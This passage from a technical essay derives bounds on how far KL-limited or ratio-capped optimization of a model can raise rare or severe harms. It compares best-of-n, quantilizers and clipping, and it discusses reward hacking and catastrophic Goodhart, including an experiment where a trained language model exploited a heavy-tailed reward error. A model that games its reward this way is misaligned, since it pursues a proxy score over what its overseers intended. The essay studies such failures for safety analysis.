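The first term of the bound on q grows exponentially with t, while the second falls only like 1/t. Setting t to half of ln(1/p) turns the first term into √p and gives

q ≤ √p + 2(B + 1/e) / ln(1/p)

For small p, the square-root term is negligible and the logarithmic term dominates. Choosing a better threshold t reduces the factor of 2. For a one-in-a-million event and a budget of 1 nat, the best t is about 9.6. The first term is then 1.5% and the second is 14.2%, so the bound is 15.7%, compared with the exact maximum of 9.5%.

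Markov's inequality is fairly tight here. In the worst-case distribution for this event, 9.5% of outputs have a log-ratio of 11.46, and the inequality allows at most 11.9% to reach that level. A mean of 1 nat is therefore compatible with a tail this heavy, but also with a far thinner one. If the log-ratio followed a normal distribution under π with mean 1 and variance 2, the divergence would again be 1 nat, yet the log-ratio would exceed 9.6 less than once in a billion outputs. The KL divergence is the same in both cases, so any budget that allows one also allows the other.

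*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) identifies the same problem in reliability engineering. One of its examples models battery failures using data from 124 lithium-ion cells, with very few failures in the tails. The paper concludes that limiting the mean log-ratio is enough for ordinary averages, but that rare events require control of all the log-ratio's moments.

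### Working backwards from a tolerable risk

Designers would usually start from the harm they can tolerate and ask what base or what budget would guarantee it. Solving kl(q‖p) = B for p gives, when q is small,

p ≈ q · e^(−1 − B/q)

Because the target q is in the denominator of an exponent, lowering it sharply reduces the base rate of harm that the guarantee requires. With a budget of 1 nat, keeping the probability of harm to 10% requires a base rate of about 1.8 in a million, which is demanding but imaginable. Keeping it to 1% requires a base rate of about 1.4 × 10^−46. If a base system with that rate had produced a billion outputs every second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them was harmful would be far below one in a quintillion. For 0.1%, the required rate is near 10^−438.

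Fixing the base and solving for the budget gives less absurd numbers, but the budgets are tiny. Suppose the base causes a catastrophe once in a billion outputs and the designers would accept once in a million, a thousandfold increase. The largest budget that guarantees this is

kl(10^−6 ‖ 10^−9) ≈ 0.0000059 nats

or about 6 millionths of a nat. That is enough for a filter that discards six of the base's outputs in every million. If training instead spread the change evenly over all outputs, their probabilities could typically move by about a third of one percent. He and colleagues' smallest allowance for a 200-token text, 20 nats, is more than three million times larger. Raising the success rate on a single problem from 1% to 90% takes at least 3.82 nats, about 650,000 times the permitted amount.

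As a rule of thumb, a budget B that guarantees the probability of harm is at most some small q can only be a small multiple of q, because B ≈ q(ln(q/p) − 1) and the logarithm is rarely large. In this example the multiple is 5.9. If the base's harm probability p were a thousand times smaller, it would be 12.8. Budgets that permit useful training are therefore far too large to guarantee one-in-a-million safety from p and B alone.

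### Real optimizers are not trying to cause harm

Nobody trains a system to cause as many catastrophes as its KL budget allows. Training for profit or approval also shifts probability among harmless outputs, as in the trading example, which uses up some of the budget without adding harm.

Statisticians have made a similar complaint about KL worst cases. In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) consider problems such as estimating the wind speed that a skyscraper must withstand when the fitted model may be wrong. They find that a KL cap, however small, typically admits models whose tail probabilities fall "at an unrealistically slow rate". *What's in a ball?* (2015) calls the resulting worst-case averages "overly pessimistic", because even a tiny cap can admit models with an infinite mean. The complaint partly applies to AI systems too, but the cases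 differ. The statistician's error comes from limited data, and nothing selects the wind's distribution for its effect on the skyscraper. An optimizer does search for particular outputs, and the reward determines whether the search leads towards harm.

The objection therefore adds the assumption that the selection process does not favour harmful outputs over comparable harmless ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows how much this assumption can achieve with a proof about reward hacks, which are outputs that earn the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The exact optimum of KL-regularized training multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so outputs with equal rewards keep their base proportions. If one in a thousand accepted answers is a hack under the base model, one in a thousand is still a hack after any amount of such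 training.

Suppose an automatic checker accepts 1% of the base's answers and one in a thousand of the accepted answers is a hack, so the base's hack rate p is one in 100,000. Training the model until nearly every answer is accepted produces a divergence of about ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and raises the hack rate to 0.1%. The exact bound for that budget allows a hack rate of up to 46%. The actual rate is so much lower almost entirely because the checker rewards hacks and honest answers equally. If it rewarded hacks even slightly more, strong enough optimization would eventually produce almost only hacks.

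The assumption fails badly under some rewards. In the stock-market example from the first section, the crash could be the profitable trade. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result for heavy-tailed rewards, those whose extreme values are not very rare. Suppose outputs with a reward above t have a base probability of 1/t², and a system raises that probability to 1/t. This adds at least 1 to the average reward for any large t. The divergence is 0.0059 nats when t = 1,000 and only 0.000013 nats when t = 1,000,000. The optimizer can therefore get the same gain with less divergence by moving to rarer outputs. If those outputs are harmful, optimization favors distributions close to the kind that reaches the bound. Kwa and colleagues add that other kinds of distribution also score highly, and that which one a system ends up with depends on how training unfolds.

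## Which further assumptions tighten the bound for rare harms?

A KL budget alone gives a weak guarantee for rare harms because the probability of a log-ratio above t can fall as slowly as 1/t. Tightening the bound requires an assumption that makes large log-ratios rarer. The strongest such assumption caps the log-ratio, while weaker ones make this probability fall exponentially in t.

### A cap on the density ratio

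Suppose that no output is more than C times as likely under π as under π0. Write 1_H for the function that equals 1 on harmful outputs and 0 elsewhere, and L for the density ratio as before. The change-of-measure identity then gives

q = E_π0[L · 1_H] ≤ C p

The bound is proportional to p, so a base that is a thousand times safer makes the bound a thousand times smaller. In the trading system, the largest ratio is 4.5, at the crash, so the bound is 4.5 × 2% = 9%. This happens to equal the true value, while the bound from the KL budget was 19.3%.

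A cap of C also implies a KL budget of ln C, because the average log-ratio can't exceed the largest one. The reverse is far from true. A KL budget of 1 nat allows a one-in-a-million harm to become 95,000 times as likely, which violates every cap below 95,000.

Guaranteeing q ≤ Cp without knowing which outputs are harmful requires capping the ratio at C for every output. If a single output has a ratio above C, the inequality fails when that output is the only harmful one.

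### A cap on the chi-squared divergence

A cap on the chi-squared divergence, the variance of L under the base, allows some large ratios but limits their mean square. L has mean 1 under the base, so subtracting p from the indicator doesn't change its average product with L − 1:

q − p = E_π0[(L − 1)(1_H − p)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. Here the mean squares are χ² and p(1−p), so

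q ≤ p + √( p(1−p) χ² )

The two sides are equal when L takes one value on the harmful outputs and another on the rest, and the same kind of distribution reaches the KL bound. For the trading system, χ² is 0.70 and the bound is 13.7%, which is between the KL and density-ratio bounds.

The two-level distribution has the smallest KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and maximum ratio of all distributions with a given q above p. Capping several of these quantities at once therefore gives a bound no tighter than the lowest of the separate bounds.

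The chi-squared bound shrinks like √p, as in Russo's lemma, because chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio. The 1-nat worst case for a one-in-a-million harm has a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000. The squaring also matters for the heavy-tailed reward from the previous section, where the optimizer raised the probability of extreme outputs from 1/t² to 1/t. As t grows, the KL divergence of that change vanishes, but its chi-squared divergence, (t−1)/(t+1), approaches 1.

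### A cap on a Rényi divergence

Rényi divergences connect all of these measures. For an order α above 1,

D_α(π‖π0) = ln( E_π0[L^α] ) / (α−1)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. It never decreases as α increases, so a cap at any order above 1 also holds at every lower order, including KL.

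Hölder's inequality generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz to powers other than 2. With powers α and α/(α−1), it gives

q = E_π0[L · 1_H] ≤ (E_π0[L^α])^(1/α) · p^((α−1)/α)

Writing D for the cap on D_α, this is

q ≤ (e^D p)^((α−1)/α)

A bound on D_α improves on a KL bound because it makes the tail of the log-ratio fall exponentially. The average of e^((α−1) × log-ratio) under π is e^((α−1)D_α), so by Markov's inequality, the probability under π that the log-ratio exceeds t is at most e^(−(α−1)(t−D_α)). With this exponential tail, the bound on harm becomes a power of p.

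Hölder's inequality gives a simple formula but not always a tight one. Data processing holds for Rényi divergences too, so the exact bound comes from the two labels "harmful" and "not harmful", as it did for KL:

q^α p^(1−α) + (1−q)^α (1−p)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)D)

Dropping the term for harmless outcomes gives the Hölder bound. The table compares the bounds with and without that term at different orders, for p = one in a million and a divergence cap of 1 nat.

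| Order α | Hölder bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 100% | 9.5% |
| 1.1 | 31% | 5.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 0.76% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.0067% | 0.0066% |
| Unlimited (density ratio) | 0.00027% | 0.00027% |

Near order 1, the Hölder bound is worse than the plain KL bound, which also applies there. From order 2 upwards, the Hölder bound is good enough for most purposes. Making the base a thousand times safer improves it 32-fold at order 2 but 178-fold at order 4.

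### Why rare events need every moment of the log-ratio

Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derived a more general inequality for engineering models that may be slightly wrong. In the notation used here, for any function g of the output and any α above 1,

ln( E_π[e^((α−1)g)] ) / (α−1) ≤ ln( E_π0[e^(αg)] ) / α + R_α(π‖π0)

To get a bound on harm, set g to 0 on the harmful outputs and to a huge negative number elsewhere. Both exponentials then turn into the indicator of harm, leaving

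ln(q) / (α−1) ≤ ln(p) / α + R_α(π‖π0)

This is the Hölder bound again, written with R_α instead of D_α. Atar and colleagues divide by α(α−1) instead of α−1, so D_α = αR_α, and Birrell and colleagues follow the same convention. Mistaking R_α for D_α makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. A limit of 1 nat on R_2 is a limit of 2 nats on D_2, which raises the Hölder bound for a one-in-a-million harm from 0.16% to 0.27%.

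Atar and colleagues call the corresponding KL formula "not useful" for rare events, where the relative error in a probability is usually what matters. For example, consider a system that takes n independent draws, with both the divergence and ln(1/p) growing in proportion to n. The KL bound is roughly the divergence divided by ln(1/p), so it settles at a constant. The Rényi bound has the difference between the two in an exponent, so it falls exponentially with n as long as ln(1/p) grows faster than D.

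A cap on the Rényi divergence at a single order still leaves out information. Birrell and colleagues point out that the Rényi divergences of all orders are together equivalent to the moment generating function of the log-ratio, which determines its mean, variance and every higher moment. They bound this whole function, then use the order that gives the tightest bound for the event in question.

For the previous section's normally distributed log-ratio, with mean 1 and variance 2 under π, D_α equals α. For a one-in-a-million harm, the Hölder bound is tightest at α ≈ 3.7, where it is 0.062%. The true maximum over all one-in-a-million events is 0.042%, while the bound from KL divergence alone is 9.5%.

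*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about small changes to a model. It bounds how quickly the logarithm of a rare event's probability p changes as a parameter moves. The standard Cauchy–Schwarz bound on this rate grows like 1/√p. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a moving mean, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for a one-in-a-million event is 1,000, while the paper's bound, which uses the moment generating function, is 5.3. The fastest-changing event of that probability has a rate of about 4.9. The chi-squared bound on harm has the same weakness because it also relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

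Birrell and colleagues consider a cap on the density ratio an "untenable restriction" in many statistical problems. In their fitted battery model, the probability of failure falls at a certain rate as the failure time approaches zero, and a cap would exclude every alternative in which it falls more slowly. They prefer to specify how the tail of the ratio falls, for example as a power law, and derive the Rényi limits from that. A cap is more practical for designers of an AI system, because they can choose a selection process that respects it.

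### Best-of-n sampling

Any of these assumptions is hard to check on a finished model. The chi-squared and higher-order Rényi divergences depend heavily on the outputs with the largest likelihood ratios, and a sample may contain none of those outputs. Using a selection rule that cannot produce large ratios is easier.

Best-of-n sampling is such a rule. It can return a harmful output only if at least one of its n draws from the base is harmful, so

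q ≤ 1 − (1−p)^n ≤ np

By the same argument, the density ratio of any single output is at most n. These bounds hold for any reward. The worst case is a reward that ranks every harmful output above every harmless one, which makes the probability of harm exactly 1 − (1−p)^n.

Most outputs stay far below the cap. When every output has a different reward, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns x as F^n − (F − π0(x))^n, where π0(x) is the base model's probability of x and F is the probability that a base-model output scores no higher than x. If x is individually unlikely, this is about nF^(n−1) times π0(x). With n = 16, such an output becomes almost 16 times as likely if it ranks near the top by reward, and about 2,000 times less likely if it ranks in the middle.

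The other divergences follow from the same picture. Let u be an output's rank as a fraction, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base and has density n u^(n−1) under best-of-n. Averaging the appropriate functions of this density gives the usual KL formula, ln n − (n−1)/n, along with

- chi-squared divergence: (n−1)²/(2n−1)
- Rényi divergence of order α: ln( n^α / (α(n−1)+1) ) / (α−1)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves all three by an equivalent argument that compares an exponential random variable with the largest of n such variables. They are exact when no two outputs have the same reward and the reward's distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing. For a finite set of outputs, they are upper bounds, by the data processing inequality. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*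 shows that the KL formula's error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the most likely output, so the formula is usually close for long texts. For example, if n = 16 and no output has a probability above one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats.

Best-of-16 therefore has known values for every measure in this section, and each one gives a different limit on a one-in-a-million harm:

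| What is known about best-of-16 | Value | Largest harm probability it allows |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 16.5% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.26 | 0.27% |
| Rényi divergence of order 4 | 2.33 nats | 0.018% |
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 0.0016% |

All four rows describe the same system. The last figure is essentially the true worst case, and the KL figure is about ten thousand times higher. An evaluation that reports only that a system is 1.84 nats from its base omits almost everything that made best-of-16 safe.

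A model fine-tuned to a divergence of 1.84 nats is therefore not guaranteed to stay within the 0.0016% cap. Developers also train models to imitate best-of-n, to avoid drawing n samples for each reply, but the cap is no longer guaranteed if the copy is even slightly imperfect. If best-of-16 causes harm with probability 16 in a million, a copy that causes harm 1% of the time can have a divergence from best-of-16 of as little as 0.054 nats.

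### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI presented as a milder alternative to maximizing, ranks the base's outputs by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f. Each output it keeps becomes 1/f times as likely, except for any at the cut-off that it only partly keeps. For any non-negative cost, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/f times the base's, which is ten times for f = 0.1 and a hundred times for f = 0.01. The proof is the same one-line argument as for a ratio cap, with the cost replacing the indicator.

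The quantilizer also has the highest expected utility of any system that guarantees an average cost of at most k/f, if the designers know only that the cost is never negative and averages at most k under the base. Such a guarantee requires a ratio of at most 1/f for every output. If some output x had a higher ratio, the entire cost might sit at x, with size k/π0(x). The base average would still be k, but the selected system's average would exceed k/f. Under this cap, a system maximizes expected utility by giving the best outputs as much probability as the cap allows, working down the ranking until the total reaches 1. That happens after a fraction f of the base, which makes the system a quantilizer.

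Adding an imitation term to the reward doesn't cap the ratio of an action's probability under the system to its probability under the base. *When to use quantilization* explains that a system that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the base tends to settle on one fixed action. The ratio for that action is one over its base probability, and this ratio has no upper limit when the actions form a continuum.

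Best-of-16 and a quantilizer with f = 1/16 both have a ratio cap of 16, so they have the same bound on harm. If we ignore ties, the quantilizer beats a random draw from the base 96.9% of the time, and best-of-16 94.1% of the time. But the quantilizer's KL divergence is higher, at 2.77 nats against 1.84, so comparing the two by KL would make it look considerably riskier.

Drawing N samples from the base and choosing uniformly at random among the best m approximates a quantilizer with f = m/N, without enumerating the base's outputs. The cap still holds exactly, so no output becomes more than N/m times as likely as under the base, because an output x appears Nπ0(x) times among the samples on average and each appearance has at most a 1/m chance of being chosen. Best-of-n is the case m = 1.

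Quantilizers are also a limiting case of optimizing reward under a Rényi cap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives the distribution with the highest expected reward under a Rényi cap of order α. Unless the cap is loose enough to allow only top-scoring outputs, that distribution removes every output with a reward r below some threshold s and reweights the rest by (r − s)^(1/(α−1)). At order 2, the weight is proportional to r − s. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the weights of the remaining outputs become equal and the distribution approaches a quantilizer.

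The optimality result assumes that the unmeasured part of an outcome can only be harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows it to be good as well as bad. If it can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either plain optimization or plain imitation of the base does better. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

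The difficulty arises when the base does a lot of harm that its benefits cancel out. Say half of the base's outputs have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average net benefit is zero, but a quantilizer with f = 1/2 might keep exactly the harmful half. The ratio cap holds, but it isn't reassuring, because the base's expected harm was already 500.

Carey also tested approximate quantilizers, neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In three simulated tasks with a misleading reward, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did substantially better in one task, at f = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, but that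 guarantee applies only to an exact quantilizer.

### Capping a model after optimization

If an optimized model has no known cap, a designer can impose one by clipping, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) do in *Conformal Policy Control*. They replace π(x) with the smaller of π(x) and c·π0(x), for some clipping level c, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

Rescaling the clipped probabilities to sum to 1 raises the cap slightly. Clipping the trading system at c = 2 cuts the crash probability from 9% to 4% and leaves probabilities that sum to 0.95, so rescaling brings the crash probability to 4.2% and the largest ratio to 2.11. Clipping has a much larger effect on the 1-nat worst case for a one-in-a-million harm, where c = 16 cuts the probability of harm from 9.5% to 0.0018% and the harmless outputs keep their relative proportions.

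Rejection sampling can draw from the distribution proportional to min(π(x), c·π0(x)) without computing its normalizing constant. The system draws x from the optimized model π, accepts it with probability min(1, c·π0(x)/π(x)), and otherwise draws again. This requires only the probability of x under both models. Training against a bounded reward with a KL penalty also bounds the ratio π(x)/π0(x) if training reaches the exact optimum.

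Prinster and colleagues choose the clipping level c from data. Starting with the most cautious level, they estimate the harm at each one by reweighting outputs from the safe model and adding an allowance for the worst possible next output. They stop before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance. Expected harm is then at most the tolerance plus a term that is small when replacing one data point hardly changes c.

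This works for fairly common failures, such as proposing a protein that cannot be made, but it doesn't scale easily to catastrophes. With n calibration outputs, the allowance is at least 1/(n+1) of the maximum harm, so a tolerance of one in a million needs about a million outputs even if none of them is harmful. For rarer events, the designer has to rely on q ≤ Cp and have another reason to believe that p is small.

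### The price of a cap

A density-ratio cap also applies to good outputs. If the base model solves a problem with probability s, a system with cap C solves it with probability at most Cs. For example, best-of-16 sampling, which has C = 16, can raise a success probability of 0.1% to at most 1.6%.

One fair way to compare the assumptions is to set each limit just high enough to let a success rate rise from 1% to 90%. A harm with an initial probability of one in a million can then reach 32% under the KL budget, 0.9% under a chi-squared cap of 80, and 0.009% under a density-ratio cap of 90.

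The cap's advantage depends on harm being much rarer than the useful outputs. To make a success with base probability s almost certain, the cap must be about 1/s, so the bound on a harm with base probability p becomes p/s. If the system must find a proof or a drug that the base would produce once in a million attempts, the cap has to be near a million, and a one-in-a-million harm could also become almost certain. If a brilliant output and a disastrous one have the same base probability, neither the base distribution nor any of these caps provides the information to distinguish them.

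A cap on the density ratio can also interfere with harmless changes that are spread over many outputs. In the normal example, where the KL divergence is 1 nat, about one output in ten has a density ratio above 16. A cap of 16 would make those outputs less likely, whether or not they are harmful. A limit on the Rényi divergences would allow this distribution unchanged and still keep the probability of a one-in-a-million harm below 0.1%.

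Clipping doesn't always reduce performance, however. When Prinster and colleagues used a small language model to search for high-scoring sequences, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80% without clipping. Moderate clipping slightly improved the search, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. The tolerances that helped were above 60%, so this result doesn't show that performance would hold up at the stricter tolerances needed for rare catastrophes.

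## How is expected harm bounded when harms differ in severity?

Two systems can cause harm equally often while one does far more damage. In the trading example, the bold trade has a severity of 1 and the crash 100, but a limit on the probability of "some harm" would count them equally. To bound the expected harm, E_π[h], designers need to know how severity varies under the base distribution, especially how quickly the probability of extreme severities falls.

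### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

Choose a number s above zero and reweight the base so that worse outputs become likelier:

π_s(x) = π0(x) e^(s·h(x)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = E_π0[e^(sh)]

This is an exponential tilt of the base, and dividing by Z(s) makes its probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of π(x)/π_s(x) equals the log-ratio minus s·h(x) plus ln Z(s). Averaging over outputs from π gives

KL(π‖π_s) = KL(π‖π0) − s·E_π[h] + ln Z(s)

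The left-hand side is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. Rearranging, and replacing KL(π‖π0) with the budget, gives

E_π[h] ≤ ( ln E_π0[e^(sh)] + B ) / s for every s > 0

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, sometimes named after Gibbs instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same argument, with a reward in place of harm, to find the distribution that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. The change-of-measure identity multiplies the density ratio by the severity at every output. This inequality separates them into one term that depends only on the base and the harm, and another that depends only on the budget.

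The inequality holds for every s, so we can use whichever s gives the lowest bound. A very small s makes B/s huge, while a very large s pushes the first term towards the worst severity the base can produce. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best s satisfies KL(π_s‖π0) = B, so π_s, the base tilted by harm, uses the whole budget. At that s, choosing π = π_s makes KL(π‖π_s) zero and turns the inequality into an equality, so the bound is the maximum expected harm within the budget. If the budget is large enough to allow a distribution that produces only the worst outputs, no such s exists and the bound is the worst severity.

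For the trading system's 0.281 nats, the best s is about 0.0247. The tilt multiplies the crash's weight by 11.8 and the bold trade's by 1.025 before rescaling. Expected harm can rise from 2.28 to at most 19.5. The selected distribution's actual expected harm is 9.56, about half that limit.

Financial mathematicians use the minimized bound as a measure of risk called the entropic value at risk. It is at least the average severity of the worst fraction e^(−B) of outcomes, because restricting the base distribution to those outcomes gives a KL divergence of exactly B nats.

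Estimating Z(s) from samples is risky because e^(sh) gives the most weight to the outputs that samples are most likely to miss. Fifty trades drawn from the base have a 36% chance of containing no crash. An engineer with a sample with no crash would compute a bound below 1 instead of 19.5.

### Severity with a maximum

If h is 1 on the harm event and 0 elsewhere, the tilt multiplies the probability of every harmful output by one factor and that of every harmless output by another. This is the same distribution that attained the binary KL bound, so the largest harm probability q again solves kl(q‖p) = B.

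Now let h take any value between 0 and M, with base mean μ. Hoeffding's lemma states that ln E_π0[e^(s(h−μ))] is at most s²M²/8. Substituting this gives

E_π[h] ≤ μ + sM²/8 + B/s

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(8B)/M, where it equals μ + M√(B/2). With M = 1, this is Pinsker's inequality.

Because e^(sh) is convex, replacing each severity with a random value that is either 0 or M and has the same mean cannot decrease Z(s). E_π[h]/M therefore satisfies the binary KL bound with p = μ/M. For the trading system, this gives a bound of 20.3, which is tighter than the 39.8 from Hoeffding's lemma and close to the exact value of 19.5.

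### Light tails

Many kinds of harm have no obvious maximum, but a bound is still possible if extreme severities are rare enough. A severity is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

ln E_π0[e^(s(h−μ))] ≤ s²σ²/2

for every s, as it would be for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The bound on the excess over the base mean is then sσ²/2 + B/s, and its minimum is √(2σ²B). Quadrupling the budget doubles the largest possible excess.

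Sub-gamma severities may have somewhat heavier tails. They satisfy

ln E_π0[e^(s(h−μ))] ≤ s²σ²/(2(1−cs)) for 0 < s < 1/c

where c measures how slowly the tail falls. Writing s as u/(1+cu) turns the bound on the excess into uσ²/2 + B/u + cB, so the minimum is

E_π[h] ≤ μ + √(2σ²B) + cB

Mroueh takes both results from a textbook by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart and applies them to reward. Earlier experiments had found that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Mroueh shows that for sub-Gaussian rewards, no algorithm can exceed this rate. Applied to harm, the same inequality is a safety guarantee because it limits how much expected harm can increase.

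The parameter σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. The trading system's severity has a standard deviation of 14.0 under the base, and using that as σ would give a bound of 12.7, below the true maximum of 19.5. The gap widens for rarer harms. For a one-in-a-million yes/no harm, the standard deviation is 0.001, but Kearns and Saul's inequality gives a smallest valid σ of 0.19. Using the standard deviation of severity in a sample as σ can therefore make the bound √(2σ²B) too low.

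The largest expected harm can be calculated exactly when severity is exponentially distributed with mean 1. Then Z(s) = 1/(1−s) for s below 1, and tilting produces another exponential distribution, with mean m = 1/(1−s). Its divergence from the base is m − 1 − ln m, which equals 1 nat when m ≈ 3.15, at s ≈ 0.68. Keeping only the worst 37% of outcomes also uses 1 nat but raises expected harm only to 2. The table shows how the largest expected harm grows with the budget when the base mean is 1.

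| Severity under the base | 0.01 nats | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, σ = 1 (bound) | 1.14 | 1.45 | 2.41 | 5.47 |
| Exponential (exact) | 1.15 | 1.52 | 3.15 | 13.6 |
| Sub-gamma, σ = 1, c = 1 (bound) | 1.15 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 15.5 |
| Heavy-tailed | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The exponential distribution is sub-gamma with σ = c = 1, so the third row gives a slightly loose bound on the second. However, a finite bound on the mean does not control the rest of the distribution. *What's in a ball?* shows that a small KL cap around an exponential model still allows models with much heavier tails and possibly infinite variances, provided their means are finite.

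### Why heavy tails remove the bound

Suppose the probability of a severity above t falls like e^(−t^θ). Raising the probability of that event to a small value q takes roughly q·t^θ nats of KL divergence when t is large, and adds at least about q·t to the expected harm. The harm gained per nat is therefore about t^(1−θ), which is constant in the exponential case (θ = 1) but grows without limit as t increases if θ is below 1. In that case, a system can do more harm for the same divergence by shifting probability to rarer and worse outcomes.

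In the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, Z(s) is infinite for every s above zero when severity is heavy-tailed, so every version of the bound is infinite. That alone would leave open whether another argument could do better. Kwa and colleagues rule this out with two theorems about rewards, which carry over directly to harm:

- If severity is heavy-tailed under the base with a finite mean, then for any level of harm and any positive budget, however small, some distribution within the budget has an expected harm above that level.
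- If severity is light-tailed, a finite budget keeps expected harm finite, and the maximum approaches the base mean as the budget approaches zero.

The heavy-tailed case is proved by raising the probability of a severity above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. These outcomes then contribute more than c to the mean. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/Pr(h > t)), where Pr is the base probability. By the definition of a heavy tail, this logarithm eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. The light-tailed case follows from Donsker–Varadhan with s = √B. As B shrinks, the first term of the bound approaches the base mean and the second, B/s = √B, goes to zero.

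For a concrete case, take a Pareto severity with Pr(h > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. The mean is 2, and a severity above a million has a base probability of 10^−12. Raising that probability to 10^−4 takes

10^−4 · ln(10^8) + (1 − 10^−4) · ln(1 − 10^−4) ≈ 0.0017 nats

Outcomes above a million have an average severity of two million, so they raise the expected harm from 2 to about 202. Someone who drew a thousand outputs from this system would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

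Expected harm can even be infinite. A distribution with Pr(h > t) = 1/t has an infinite mean. Its density ratio to the Pareto base is t/2, so its KL divergence from the base is the average of ln(t/2) under it, which is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats. Because KL divergence is convex, a system that follows this distribution 1% of the time and the base otherwise has a divergence of at most 0.0031 nats, but its expected harm is still infinite. *What's in a ball?* proves more generally that any tail behaviour possible at some finite divergence is also possible at an arbitrarily small one, so tightening the budget does not exclude any type of tail.

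### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues developed their theorems to study proxy rewards, the measured scores that training optimizes. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. If V is light-tailed and X makes U heavy-tailed, some distributions that barely diverge from the base have enormous proxy rewards but no more true utility than the base. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

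In this result, optimization fails to increase utility, which is less severe than the name suggests. If V's lower tail is also light, the second theorem implies that utility cannot fall far below the base's when the divergence is small. Expected harm can be unlimited only if the harm itself is heavy-tailed.

The result applies to language models as well as to abstract distributions. A language model builds a text one token at a time, and if the reward depends only on the finished text, such a model can reproduce any distribution over texts. Kwa and colleagues use this to construct a model with a small KL divergence and an arbitrarily high average reward.

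They also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true utility of the KL-regularized optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The same difference between light and heavy tails appears, under slightly stronger conditions, when outputs are instead filtered for a proxy reward above some threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score usually means a very large error, so as the threshold rises, the filter eventually stops favouring outputs with higher utility.

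Independence between error and utility is a strong assumption, and it can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of utility. In the paper's counterexample, utility V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Both utility and error have light tails, but almost all outputs with an extremely high proxy reward have utility between −1 and 1 and a large error. As the proxy reward threshold rises, the average utility of the outputs above it approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but among outputs with utility between −1 and 1, those near 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, so they eventually make up almost all of the outputs that pass.

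In one of two small experiments illustrating the theory, Kwa and colleagues drew utilities and errors from known distributions and applied best-of-n selection with n up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, utility kept rising as n grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors and heavy-tailed utilities, it rose and later fell. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose significantly above zero.

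In the other experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, which they treated as the true utility, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a set divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The run shows that training can find outputs that exploit a heavy-tailed error, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward models have such errors, because the researchers added this one deliberately. Clipping the reward would have prevented the failure.

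### Do real rewards and harms have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier might indicate a heavy tail but another test was consistent with a light one.

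Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the paper also reports the search for high-scoring token sequences described earlier. The best sequence scored only 2.24 with Starling, compared with an average of 0.33 for the base model. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.019, less than the 0.026 the paper reports.

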